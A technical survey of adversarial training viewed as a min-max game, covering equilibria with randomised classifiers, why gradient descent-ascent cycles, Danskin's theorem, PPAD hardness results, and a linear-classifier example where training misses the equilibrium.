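Pydi and Jog call the equilibrium pure, but their attacker, like that of Meunier and colleagues, may split an example between several destinations. Splitting matters if the outer points lie at −2 and 2 instead of −1 and 1. The constant classifier still has a worst-case error rate of 1/2. To force that rate, the attacker has to send half of the middle data to −1 and half to 1, where it meets the positive examples. If the middle data had to stay together, it could meet the positive examples from only one of the outer points, and the attacker could force an error rate of only 1/4.

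*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco-Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that with two classes, for any randomised classifier, some deterministic classifier has an adversarial risk at least as low. To see why, let h(z) be the probability that the randomised classifier answers "positive" on input z. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that answers "positive" when h(z) exceeds t. Suppose the worst perturbation of a negative example raises h to 0.7. The randomised classifier then errs with probability 0.7, and the deterministic one errs for the 70% of thresholds below 0.7. The same reasoning works for positive examples. The average adversarial risk over all thresholds therefore equals that of the randomised classifier, and at least one threshold does no worse than the average.

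This argument gives the constant classifier when applied to the coin toss between the left and right classifiers. The probability h is 1/2 for inputs more than 1/2 away from 0, and 0 for closer inputs. Thresholds below 1/2 give a classifier that answers "positive" on both sides, whose adversarial risk is 1. Higher thresholds give the constant classifier, whose risk is 1/2. The average of the two risks is 3/4, which is the risk of the coin toss.

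With three classes, the thresholding argument fails, and randomising can help even if the defender can use any classifier. If the three corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2ε each hold an example of a different class, the attacker can move any two examples to the midpoint between them, but cannot bring all three together. A deterministic classifier gives one label at each midpoint, so it can protect at most one example and has an adversarial risk of at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels at each midpoint has a risk of 1/2. The attacker can force a risk of at least 1/2 by sending each example to either of its two midpoints with equal probability.

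*On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2023) proves that an optimal classifier exists for any number of classes if classifiers may output probabilities. In the triangle, the optimal classifier has to split its probability between classes for some inputs.

Another extension concerns surrogate losses, the continuous functions that training uses in place of the 0-1 loss. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves that the two values are equal and that both players have optimal strategies when the classifier may be any measurable function. The classifier's outputs may be infinite, so an optimal classifier exists even when the loss keeps falling as the outputs grow. A network with finite weights cannot produce infinite outputs.

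The results fit together as follows, where "whole" means that each example has one destination and "split" means that the attacker may divide it:

| Result | Classifiers | Attacker's moves | Penalty | Does the classifier randomise? | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pinot and colleagues, trivial case** | Two classes, continuous boundary function | Whole | No | No | Pure, in their example |
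| **Pinot and colleagues, main theorem** | Same | Whole | Yes | No | None, if the classifier has a boundary |
| **Meunier and colleagues** | Any parametric family, bounded loss | Split | No | Yes | Approximate; exact for finite families |
| **Pydi and Jog** | Two classes, any decision region, 0-1 loss | Split | No | No | Exact |
| **Frank and Niles-Weed** | Two classes, any function, surrogate loss | Split | No | No | Exact |
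| **García Trillos and colleagues** | Any number of classes, any function | Split | No | Yes | An optimal classifier exists |

### Which classifiers go with which attacks

If one of these games has a saddle point, every optimal classifier forms a saddle point with every optimal attack, because optimal strategies are interchangeable. In the three-point example with any decision region allowed, always answering "negative" and always answering "positive" are both optimal. One optimal attack moves all the data to 0. Another leaves the data at the outer points in place and moves half of the middle data to each outer point. All four combinations are saddle points with value 1/2.

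In the extreme case, the two classes are more than 2ε apart. Meunier and colleagues note that a classifier that labels each input by its nearest class then has an adversarial risk of 0. Every attack is optimal, since none can guarantee a risk above 0, and each forms a saddle point with this classifier.

Not all differences between optimal classifiers matter. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, treats two optimal decision regions as equivalent if every region that contains their overlap and lies within their union is also optimal. In the three-point example, always answering "negative" is equivalent to answering "positive" only above 3, because the attacker cannot move any data there. But it is not equivalent to always answering "positive", because the left classifier's region lies between the two and is not optimal, with an adversarial risk of 1.

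In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), Frank shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, minimising a convex surrogate loss under attack also minimises the adversarial error rate exactly when the optimal classifier is unique in this sense. The three-point example lacks this uniqueness. Its left classifier is the sign of −z − 1/2. Dividing this function by 100 leaves every decision unchanged but makes all the outputs close to zero. The worst-case logistic loss is then 0.698, very close to the lowest possible value of 0.693. The attacker can still make this classifier misclassify every example, whereas the best classifier errs on only half of them.

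### Whether randomised classifiers help in practice

Pinot and colleagues prove that, when the attacker incurs a penalty, any deterministic classifier can be improved by mixing it with a best response to the best attack on it. In the three-point game with λ = 0.1, such a mixture uses the constant classifier 90% of the time and the classifier that is perfect on unaltered data the other 10%. This lowers the worst-case payoff from 0.5 to 0.45. But an attacker who ignores the penalty can raise the mixture's error rate to 0.55, which is worse than the constant classifier's 0.5.

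To apply the idea to images, they trained one network adversarially, then trained a second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples computed against the first. Their randomised classifier uses the first network 80% of the time and the second otherwise. On CIFAR-10, it was 55% accurate under a 100-step PGD attack designed for mixtures, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On unaltered images, it was 80% accurate, compared with 83% for adversarial training alone.

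The attack on the mixture appears to have been too weak. An attacker could ignore the second network and reuse an attack on the first. If the first network is as vulnerable as the adversarially trained one in the comparison, the mixture's accuracy under that attack is at most 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%, even if the second network gets every image right. The attack designed for the mixture left its accuracy at 55%, so it was less effective than attacking the first network alone.

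Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, argued that such attacks give a false sense of security. They developed a stronger attack for mixtures and found that randomised ensembles were more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained models. Pinot and colleagues' 55% is therefore best read as the result of one attack in 2020, not as good evidence that randomising made the classifier more robust.

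Mixtures are harder to attack than single models, which also makes them harder to evaluate. The worst perturbation for a single linear classifier is easy to compute. Meunier and colleagues show that finding it for a mixture of linear classifiers is NP-hard, because the attacker must find one direction that fools as many of them as possible. Gradients can also cancel, as in the three-point example, where the left classifier's loss at 0 increases towards the left and the right classifier's increases equally fast towards the right. The average loss has zero gradient there, so a gradient attack that starts exactly at 0 doesn't move, although a random starting point avoids the problem here.

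Meunier and colleagues report a smaller gain from mixtures. They trained up to four networks together on CIFAR-10 and tested them with a stronger attack adapted to mixtures. The mixtures beat standard adversarial training by a little over one percentage point, but training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. In another experiment, with five networks, the mixture appeared most robust at the end of training when tested with a 20-step attack. Under a 100-step attack, its accuracy fell from 47.6% about halfway through training to 45.3% at the end. A difference of one or two points between methods can therefore depend on which attack the researchers use.

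Even a real gain might not come from the randomness. In an illustration by Pinot and colleagues, an attacker succeeds on 8 examples against an ordinary classifier, on 7 after adversarial training, and on an average of 6.5 against a mixture. If 6.5 is the mixture's true worst case, the thresholding argument implies that some deterministic classifier loses at most 6 examples to the attacker. For a mixture of several networks, that classifier is a vote with a suitable threshold. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a related method that draws the random numbers once, in advance, and takes a majority vote over the resulting classifiers. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible perturbations. Randomising still has one practical advantage, because it runs a single network for each input, whereas a vote has to run them all.

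*Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) calls an attacker "oblivious" if it knows the defender's probabilities but not the outcome of the random draw. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a randomised model has a lower worst-case loss against such an attacker than any deterministic model. Real attackers may be able to try again, however. If an attack on one example succeeds with probability 1/2 and the defender makes a new draw each time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 97%.

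The case for randomising is stronger in some related problems. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies people who change their features to obtain a better decision, and gives conditions under which the best randomised classifier outperforms the best deterministic one. It also warns that existing regulations may limit randomised decisions in some areas.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) measures how much the defender gains by keeping its choice secret. In one of its games, the defender chooses between a defended and an undefended model, and the attacker chooses which kind of model to compute the attack on. On CIFAR-10, this game has a pure equilibrium in which both choose a defended model and accuracy under attack is 70.53%, so the defender gains nothing from secrecy. Another game has a mixed equilibrium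 in which the defender uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time. Compared with games in which both sides choose at once, letting the attacker see the defender's choice lowered accuracy in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and data set, by at most 1.04 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

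## Why training may not converge

A game can have a saddle point that a training algorithm never reaches. A simple example is f(x, y) = xy, where both players may choose any real number. The only saddle point is (0, 0), yet gradient descent-ascent moves away from it at every step.

### Circles around a saddle point

In simultaneous gradient descent-ascent, both players compute their gradients at the current pair and then move at the same time. For f = xy, the gradient is y with respect to x and x with respect to y, so a step of size h gives

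x′ = x − hy and y′ = y + hx.

The new squared distance from the saddle point is

(x − hy)² + (y + hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²),

because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, the pair goes round the saddle point about once every 63 steps and ends each turn 37% farther away. With h = 0.01, it ends each turn about 3% farther away.

In the limit of infinitely small steps, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. The squared distance from the origin then changes at the rate −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the pair moves in a circle. Shrinking the step sizes doesn't help either. If step n has size 1/n, the distance at most roughly doubles and never falls, and the pair keeps circling. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) describes each path as approaching a closed orbit that depends on its starting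 point.

Other learning rules cycle too. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies players who favour the strategies that would have worked best so far, with a penalty that prevents abrupt switches. In zero-sum games, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the two players use different penalties.

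The average of the pairs can still converge. In the game xy, each step of size h adds hx to y, so the sum of the first N values of x is (y_N − y_0)/h, where y_0 and y_N are the first and last values of y. The sum of the y values has the same form. After 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the current pair is 1.65 times its starting distance from the saddle point, but the average of all the pairs is less than 2.7% of that starting distance away. The step size has to suit the length of the run, because if h stays at 0.1 forever, the distance grows exponentially and the average eventually diverges too.

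Averaging works more generally if the payoff is convex in x and concave in y, because the payoff of an average model is then no higher than the average payoff of the models. This need not hold for neural networks. Averaging the weights of two equally good networks can produce a network that outputs 0 for every input, as in the earlier example with two ReLU units.

### Extragradient and optimistic steps

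The extragradient method looks one step ahead. It takes a trial step, computes the gradients at the trial pair, then returns to the original pair and uses those gradients for the real step. For f = xy, this gives

x′ = x − h(y + hx) and y′ = y + h(x − hy),

which multiplies the squared distance by 1 − h² + h⁴. This factor is below 1 whenever h is between 0 and 1, so the pair spirals inwards.

Extragradient needs two gradient evaluations per step. The optimistic gradient method needs only one, because it reuses the gradient from the previous trial pair to make the next trial step. A further option is to keep ordinary gradient steps but let the players alternate, so that y responds to the new x. In the game xy, this keeps x² − hxy + y² constant, so for h below 2 the pair stays on an ellipse. The methods compare as follows:

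| Method | Factor on the distance per step | At h = 0.1 | Gradient evaluations per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous descent-ascent** | √(1 + h²) | 1.0050 | 1 |
| **Alternating descent-ascent** | 1 on average | 1 | 1 |
| **Extragradient** | √(1 − h² + h⁴) | 0.9950 | 2 |
| **Optimistic gradient** | √((1 + √(1 − 4h²))/2) in the long run, for h below 1/2 | 0.9949 | 1 |

At h = 0.1, both extragradient and the optimistic method end each turn about 27% closer to the saddle point.

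These calculations assume exact gradients. Training on small batches gives noisy ones, and Hsieh and colleagues point out that noise can keep both methods from converging even in games as simple as xy. Known remedies include reducing the noise and using special step-size schedules.

### Attractors without stationary points

When ordinary gradient descent minimises a single smooth function, each sufficiently small step lowers the function unless the gradient is zero, so the algorithm can't return to where it started. In a min-max problem, one player's step lowers the payoff and the other's raises it, so no single quantity has to improve.

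Hsieh and colleagues analyse a broad family of methods for such problems, including descent-ascent, extragradient, the optimistic method and their alternating versions. As the step sizes shrink, all of these methods approach the same continuous-time motion, in which x moves down its gradient and y moves up its own. If this motion has an attractor, meaning a set that draws in every nearby path, all the methods converge to it with high probability when they start close enough and take small enough steps. But an attractor may contain no stationary pair, where both gradients are zero.

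Their first example changes the game xy only slightly:

f(x, y) = xy + s(y²/2 − y⁴/4), with s small, such as 0.01.

The only stationary pair is still (0, 0). Near it, the new term pushes y away from 0, while far from it the fourth power pulls y back. On a circle of radius r, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8, so the two effects cancel when r² = 4/3, or r is about 1.15. Paths that start inside or outside this circle settle near it.

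Extragradient has the same problem. Close to the origin, each step multiplies the distance to the origin by about 1 − h²/2, but the new term multiplies it by about 1 + sh/2. Once h has fallen below s, the second effect is larger and the distance grows.

The algorithms end up with poor models in this game, even though the best one is easy to find. If x = 0, the maximiser can get at most s/4, or 0.0025, and every other x has a higher worst case. On the circle, x moves between about −1.15 and 1.15, and at either extreme the maximiser could get about 4.3.

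The second example has a good solution at about (0.08, 0.4), and a method that starts close enough will converge to it. But a closed orbit surrounds the solution and repels any path that approaches from outside. Those paths end up on a larger orbit, which contains no stationary pair. Averaging is misleading here because the averages converge to a pair that is not stationary. Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts its step sizes, and several methods that use second derivatives also failed on both examples.

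Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such orbits occur in large experiments. Their theory allows several attack steps for each model step but assumes that each attack continues from the previous one. Standard adversarial training restarts every attack from a random point, so their theorems do not directly describe it.

### Structure that guarantees convergence

Curvature can stop the cycling. If the game xy gains the term (a/2)(x² − y²), with a positive, the payoff curves upwards in x and downwards in y. A simultaneous step of size h then multiplies the distance from the origin by √((1 − ah)² + h²), which is below 1 if h is less than 2a/(1 + a²). With a = 0.1, the distance shrinks for any step size below about 0.198. More generally, if the linear approximation of the motion around a stationary pair contracts towards that pair, the methods that Hsieh and colleagues study converge to it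 with high probability from nearby starting points.

Other results assume a weak Minty solution, which is a pair that the update direction never points away from by more than a fixed multiple of the gradient's squared length. The almost bilinear game above has such a solution at the origin, but methods with shrinking steps still end up on the circle. An algorithm that relies on this condition therefore can't let its steps become arbitrarily small.

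When the payoff is concave in the attack but not convex in the model, an algorithm can find a model where a smoothed version of the worst-case loss φ(x) = max_y f(x, y) has a slope of at most e. Wu, Gu and Yang (2026) prove in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* that a broad class of gradient methods needs on the order of 1/e³ gradient evaluations in the worst case, or 1/e⁶ if the gradients are noisy. The best known methods match these rates, up to a logarithmic factor for exact gradients. Halving e therefore multiplies the number of evaluations by about 8 with exact gradients and 64 with noisy ones. Minimising a single smooth function takes only on the order of 1/e² evaluations with exact gradients and 1/e⁴ with noisy ones.

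The loss of a neural network is not concave in the perturbation, so these rates don't apply to it. A weaker assumption, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, requires the squared slope of the payoff in y to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current payoff and its maximum. The payoff may then be nonconcave, but its slope can be zero only at the maximum. The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition generalises this by allowing other powers of the slope. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, attacks on image classifiers stopped at many separate local maxima with similar but not identical losses, which suggests that the classifiers don't satisfy even this condition.

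Lu and Wang (2025), in *A first-order method for constrained nonconvex-nonconcave minimax optimization*, require the condition only for attacks that are already close to the worst one. One of their examples is the payoff −x² sin y, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and a little below 2π/3. The worst attack is y = 0. At y = π/2 the slope is zero although the payoff is well below its maximum, so the global condition fails, but the local condition holds. Their algorithm starts from the previous attack, improves it, and then updates the model using the gradient at the improved attack. They prove a bound on the number of gradient evaluations it needs to get near a stationary point of the worst-case loss. The bound depends on the strength of the local condition, and they caution that an efficient method may be hard to develop without a condition of this kind.

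Luo and colleagues avoid assuming concavity by sampling attacks from the whole permitted set. They compute the loss at each sampled attack and add the gain that a single gradient step from there is guaranteed to achieve. If every permitted attack lies within distance β of a sample, the error in the estimated worst-case loss is at most proportional to β², compared with β for plain sampling. They tested the method on a toy problem and on logistic regression with two small data sets. But covering a high-dimensional set takes many samples. Halving β in m dimensions multiplies the number needed by about 2^m, and even a small MNIST image has 784 pixels.

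### Danskin's theorem and tied attacks

As described earlier, adversarial training relies on Danskin's theorem when it updates the weights as if the attack were fixed. The full theorem, which John Danskin published in 1967, also covers attacks that tie. Suppose that f is continuous, that its gradient in x exists and is continuous in both variables, and that the set of attacks is compact. When the model moves from x in direction d, the worst-case loss φ then changes at the rate

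φ′(x; d) = max ∇ₓf(x, y) · d,

where the maximum is over all attacks y that are worst for x. If several attacks are tied, moving in direction d lowers φ only if it lowers the loss under every one of them.

The corollary of Mądry and colleagues, that a nonzero gradient at any worst attack shows how to lower φ, failed earlier for f = xy. There the model was already optimal at the tie, so no direction could lower φ. The corollary can also fail when the model could still be improved. Give the model two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and let the attacker choose y between −1 and 1. The payoff is

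f = a + 3by, so φ = a + 3|b|.

This payoff is linear in the weights and in the attack, and the game meets all of Sion's conditions. At a = 0, b = 0, every attack gives a payoff of 0. If training happens to use y = 1, the gradient in the weights is (1, 3), and a step of size h leads to a = −h, b = −3h. The payoff under y = 1 falls to −10h, but under y = −1 it rises to 8h, so the worst-case loss goes up however small h is. Reducing a alone would have lowered the loss under every attack.

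In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues showed that, contrary to the usual reading of Danskin's theorem, a gradient descent step computed at an optimal adversarial example may increase the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, a step that makes the model less sensitive to one adversarial example may make it more sensitive to others.

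Their remedy computes several adversarial examples for the same input and looks for the best weighted average of the gradients. In the example above, the attacks y = 1 and y = −1 have gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), so the step lowers a and leaves b unchanged. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that this method raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and made training more stable. But PGD did better on networks that combined relu units with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network, and they say current theory can't explain why.

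Training can still make progress after a step that raises the worst-case loss. In the example, the next worst attack is y = −1, with gradient (1, −3), and the next step leads to a = −2h, b = 0. The worst-case loss rises by 8h and then falls by 10h, for a net drop of 2h. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the version of Danskin's theorem for losses that are convex in the weights. For such losses, the gradient at any worst attack is a subgradient of φ, which is the slope of a line or plane that touches φ at the current model and never lies above it. A small enough subgradient step brings a non-optimal model closer to every optimal one, even if the step raises φ. This argument fails for a neural network because its loss isn't convex in the weights.

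Exact ties are also rare. If the loss never changes too steeply with the weights, φ has a gradient at almost every point. But near-ties cause similar trouble when steps are large. At a = 0, b = 0.01, only y = 1 is worst, and its gradient gives a direction that lowers φ, but only for steps smaller than 0.0075. A step of size 0.1 overshoots and raises φ from 0.03 to 0.77.

### Attacks that miss the worst perturbation

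Danskin's theorem also assumes that the attack is the worst one possible. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD training, because PGD may not find the worst attack. It adds that PGD training still seems to produce good robustness in practice, at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

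*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that a missed attack can stop training. Suppose the loss has two local maxima in the perturbation. At one of them the loss is 0.1 whatever the weight x, and at the other it is x². When x = 1, the true worst-case loss is 1 and its gradient is 2, so the defender should reduce x. A search that stops at the lower maximum finds a loss of 0.1 and a gradient of 0, so the defender leaves x unchanged. If the loss at the lower maximum were 0.5 − 0.1x instead, the gradient there would be −0.1, and the defender would increase x, which raises the true worst-case loss.

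Even an attack that causes nearly the highest loss can push the weights in the wrong direction. In the previous example, at a = 0, b = 0.01, the attacks y = 1 and y = −1 produce losses of 0.03 and −0.03, but they push b in opposite directions. Strong concavity in the attack, meaning that the loss curves downwards by at least a fixed amount μ in every direction, would prevent this. An attack whose loss is within δ of the maximum then lies within √(2δ/μ) of the worst attack. If moving the attack by one unit changes the gradient in the weights by at most L, the error in that gradient is at most L√(2δ/μ). The local condition that Lu and Wang assume limits the error in a similar way.

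### PPAD and the search for stationary pairs

Complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that any algorithm can remove these difficulties for all smooth payoffs, at least if the goal is to find a first-order stationary pair. Such a pair always exists on compact, convex sets, but the proof by Brouwer's theorem doesn't provide a fast way to find it.

PPAD is a class of search problems of this kind. Its standard problem, End-of-the-Line, concerns a graph in which every node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. Given a node where a line starts, the task is to find the end of some line or another start. One must exist because a finite line with a start also has an end. The graph is specified by two short programs that compute the next and previous nodes for any given node. If each node's label has 100 binary digits, there can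 be about 10³⁰ nodes, and following the line one arrow at a time may take nearly that many steps.

If any PPAD-hard problem had an algorithm whose running time grew only polynomially with the size of the input, End-of-the-Line would have one too. Nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible.

Descent-ascent also has no measure of progress like the loss in gradient descent. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* links this lack to the tendency of such algorithms to cycle.

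Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis gave the first major hardness result in 2021. They proved that finding an approximate stationary pair is PPAD-hard when the players face joint constraints, so that the choices open to one depend on what the other chooses. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, found a simpler proof that shows why the joint constraints help. Take a vector-valued function F for which a certain equilibrium point is hard to find, and let

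f(x, y) = (x − y) · F(x),

where the constraints keep x and y very close together. The gradient in x is then approximately F(x), and the gradient in y is exactly −F(x). Since the players move in opposite directions along their gradients, both want to move along −F(x), and a stationary pair reveals the equilibrium point of F. Their proof works even for a payoff that is quadratic in x and linear in y.

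Adversarial training has no constraint of this kind. The attacker's budget is the same for every choice of weights, and the set of weights the defender can choose from does not depend on the attack. The 2021 result therefore left open whether finding a stationary pair is hard in games like adversarial training.

Some results for independent choices came from symmetric games, where f(x, y) = −f(y, x). Anagnostides and colleagues proved that if both players run the same algorithm in such a game, they can't always reach a stationary pair in polynomial time unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm. Players who start at the same point and follow the same rule always make the same choice, so they can only reach a stationary pair with x = y, and such pairs are PPAD-hard to find. But the game between an attacker and a classifier is not symmetric.

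In February 2026, Martino Bernasconi and Matteo Castiglioni settled the general question in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proving that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each player picks a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and neither player's choice restricts the other's options. This was difficult to prove because hardness proofs for general games often make one player imitate the other, and in a zero-sum game, if one player gains from being close to the other, the other gains from moving away.

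The construction turns a Boolean circuit into a payoff. Each wire corresponds to a group of the minimiser's variables and a matching group of the maximiser's. The wire carries a 1 if the two groups are far apart and a 0 if they are close. The payoff gives the players incentives that should make every wire carry the output of the gate that feeds it. Finding values that satisfy all the gates is PPAD-hard, because the circuit may contain loops.

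A wire also feeds other gates, whose terms in the payoff disturb the players' incentives at that wire. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore make many copies of each variable and add a correction of a different strength to each copy, so that the correction nearly cancels the disturbance for some copies. A gate can also fail because the two groups stay close together when the wire should carry a 1. A fixed-point argument shows that the construction can't rule out such failures, so the payoff at each gate includes a second PPAD-hard problem, and any such failure yields a solution to it. Every stationary pair therefore gives a solution to at least one of the two hard problems.

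*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) proves CLS-hardness for the smallest possible case, where each player picks a single number. CLS is the class of problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS, and PLS is the class of local searches in which every move improves a score. In the line-following problem that corresponds to CLS, a number attached to each node increases along every line, so the graph has no loops. CLS-hardness is weaker than PPAD-hardness, but this result holds for just two variables, whereas the number of variables in the February construction grows with the size of the circuit.

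With only two variables, an algorithm can still check a fine grid of pairs, using about 1/e² evaluations for accuracy e. The problem becomes hard when many correct digits are needed. Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that any deterministic algorithm that can only query the payoff's values and gradients needs at least on the order of 1/√e queries in the worst case. Every two additional digits of accuracy multiply this lower bound by 10. Their paper also cites other 2026 papers that prove PPAD-hardness for quadratic payoffs with independent choices, but those results again need a growing number of variables.

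### Hardness and the worst-case loss

Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved that no algorithm is fast for every smooth payoff, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm. They present this theorem as a more fundamental reason for the difficulties that practitioners have had with adversarial systems. That goes further than their proof, which uses payoffs that encode specially designed circuits and doesn't show that an image classifier's loss resembles them. Finding a stationary point of a single smooth function to very high accuracy is also CLS-hard, yet gradient descent routinely trains neural networks.

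The theorems also concern pairs that are stationary for both players, but adversarial training needs only a model with a low worst-case loss. As the earlier examples of local solutions showed, a stationary pair may have a high worst-case loss, and the most robust model may not belong to any stationary pair. Failing to find a stationary pair therefore doesn't mean failing to find a robust model. The defender's problem is still hard, since even finding the worst attack on a fixed network is NP-hard in general.

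In the game xy, the defender chooses x to minimize the loss, and the attacker always responds with the y between −1 and 1 that maximizes it. The worst-case loss is therefore |x|. A defender who starts at x = 0.95 and takes steps of size 0.1 reaches 0.05 after nine steps, then alternates between 0.05 and −0.05. The attack switches between 1 and −1 forever, so x and y never converge. But the worst-case loss stays at 0.05, close to the minimum of 0, and smaller steps would bring it closer.

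## A linear classifier whose equilibrium training misses

Adversarial training can fail to reach an equilibrium even when one exists and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust. Balcan and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier, in a game simple enough to work out both the equilibrium and the path of training by hand.

### The game

Each example has a label c, which is 1 or −1, and features z₁, z₂, …. Feature j has mean μ_j in class 1 and −μ_j in class −1, and the features are independent given the label. Their distributions can otherwise have any shape, whereas earlier work on such models typically assumed they were normal. The classifier has one weight x_j per feature and predicts the sign of Σ x_j z_j. The attacker can change each feature by up to ε.

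The margin on a perturbed example is m = c Σ x_j(z_j + δ_j), and the payoff is

f(x, y) = E[max(0, 1 − m)] + (λ/2) Σ x_j².

The first term is the hinge loss, which is zero when the margin is at least 1 and grows linearly as the margin falls below 1. The second term penalizes large weights, with strength λ.

Balcan and colleagues call feature j non-robust if |μ_j| is at most ε, because the attacker can then move the means of both classes to zero or past it. This definition depends only on the means. They point out in their appendix that two classes can have the same mean on a feature but distributions shaped so differently that no permitted attack makes them look alike. The feature still counts as non-robust. Conversely, a feature whose class means are 2.1ε apart counts as robust, although an attack can almost align the two distributions.

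The hinge loss, like the logistic loss, is convex in the perturbation, so Sion's theorem does not guarantee a saddle point. The non-existence theorem of Pinot and colleagues does not apply either, because this attacker incurs no penalty for perturbing an example.

### Why the weights keep changing sign

In each round of the idealised training loop described earlier, the attacker makes a best response, and then the defender does. As in logistic regression, the worst perturbation is δ_j = −cε · sign(x_j), or zero if x_j is zero. This perturbation is the same for every example in a class, so it shifts the whole class without changing its shape. After the attack, feature j in class 1 has mean μ_j − ε if its weight x_j was positive and μ_j + ε if it was negative. With μ_j = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, these means are −0.01 and 0.03.

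The defender's new weight can't have the opposite sign to the attacked mean. Suppose the attacked mean in class 1 is −0.01 but the defender gives the feature a positive weight. The feature then lowers the margin on average in both classes. Its variation around that average can't reduce the expected loss, because the hinge loss is convex and the feature is independent of the others. Setting the weight to zero therefore doesn't raise the expected loss, and it lowers the penalty, so the positive weight was not optimal. So a non-robust feature with a nonzero weight in one round has a weight of the opposite sign, or zero, in the next.

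For example, take 2,000 non-robust features with these numbers and λ = 0.01. Ignore random variation, and suppose that half of the weights start positive and half negative. The defender wants a margin of 1 from the smallest possible weights, which makes the weights proportional to the attacked means. The squares of the attacked means add up to 1,000 × 0.0001 + 1,000 × 0.0009 = 1, so the weights here are equal to the attacked means:

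| | First half: attacked mean and new weight | Second half: attacked mean and new weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Round 1** | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| **Round 2** | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| **Round 3** | −0.01 | 0.03 |

After each refit, the margin on the perturbed data is 1 and the payoff is 0.005. The attacker's next move lowers the margin to −0.6 and raises the payoff to 1.605, which is worse than the payoff of 1 for a classifier with all weights at zero. On unaltered data the margin is 0.2, so the classifier gets every example right. This accuracy depends on the weights starting with mixed signs. If they all started positive, they would later alternate between −0.05 and 0.017, and the classifier would get every unaltered example wrong whenever they were negative.

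### When the weights never converge

Sign changes alone don't rule out convergence, since the weights could shrink towards zero as they flip. To exclude this, Balcan and colleagues consider data with one robust feature, which equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. All the other features have positive means smaller than ε/2. Let M be the square root of the sum of the squares of these means, and let σ, which is at least 1, be an upper bound on the features' standard deviations. The weights never converge if

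p < 1 − σ/(2M) − λ/(4M²) − σ/√(2λ).

If p is 0.7, σ is 1 and λ is 10, then 10,000 non-robust features with mean 0.1 are enough. The condition requires a large penalty and many non-robust features that together predict the label better than the robust feature does.

Under this condition, a fixed share of the total squared weight always remains on the non-robust features. If the weights converged, the changes between rounds would shrink to zero. Each change is at least as large as the weights that flip, so those weights would shrink to zero too, and because they hold a fixed share of the total, so would all the others. But the best classifier for the perturbed data always stays a certain distance from zero, because some other classifier has a lower payoff than one with tiny weights, so the weights can't converge.

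The guaranteed share can be very small. With the numbers above and ε = 0.25, it is about 0.05% of the squared weight. That is enough for the proof, and small weights on 10,000 features can together influence the output as much as a single robust feature.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with 2,000 features, adding a robust feature with p = 0.7 would hardly change the weights, and they would still alternate forever. Yet λ is only 0.01 in that example, and even the sharper version of the condition in the paper's appendix would require it to be above 2.

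### The equilibrium

The game does have a saddle point in pure strategies, which Balcan and colleagues construct directly. Take all the means to be positive. The attacker shifts each robust feature by the full ε towards the other class but shifts each non-robust feature only by its own mean:

δ_j = −cε for robust features, and δ_j = −cμ_j for non-robust ones.

With μ_j = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the attacker uses only half of the budget on the non-robust features.

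After this attack, every non-robust feature has mean zero in both classes. The earlier argument about signs rules out positive and negative weights for these features, so their best weight is zero. The robust features still have positive means after the attack, so their weights are positive or zero. The attacker can't increase the loss by changing the attack, because it already shifts the robust features in the worst way for the classifier, and changing features with zero weight doesn't affect the loss. The classifier and the attack are therefore best responses to each other.

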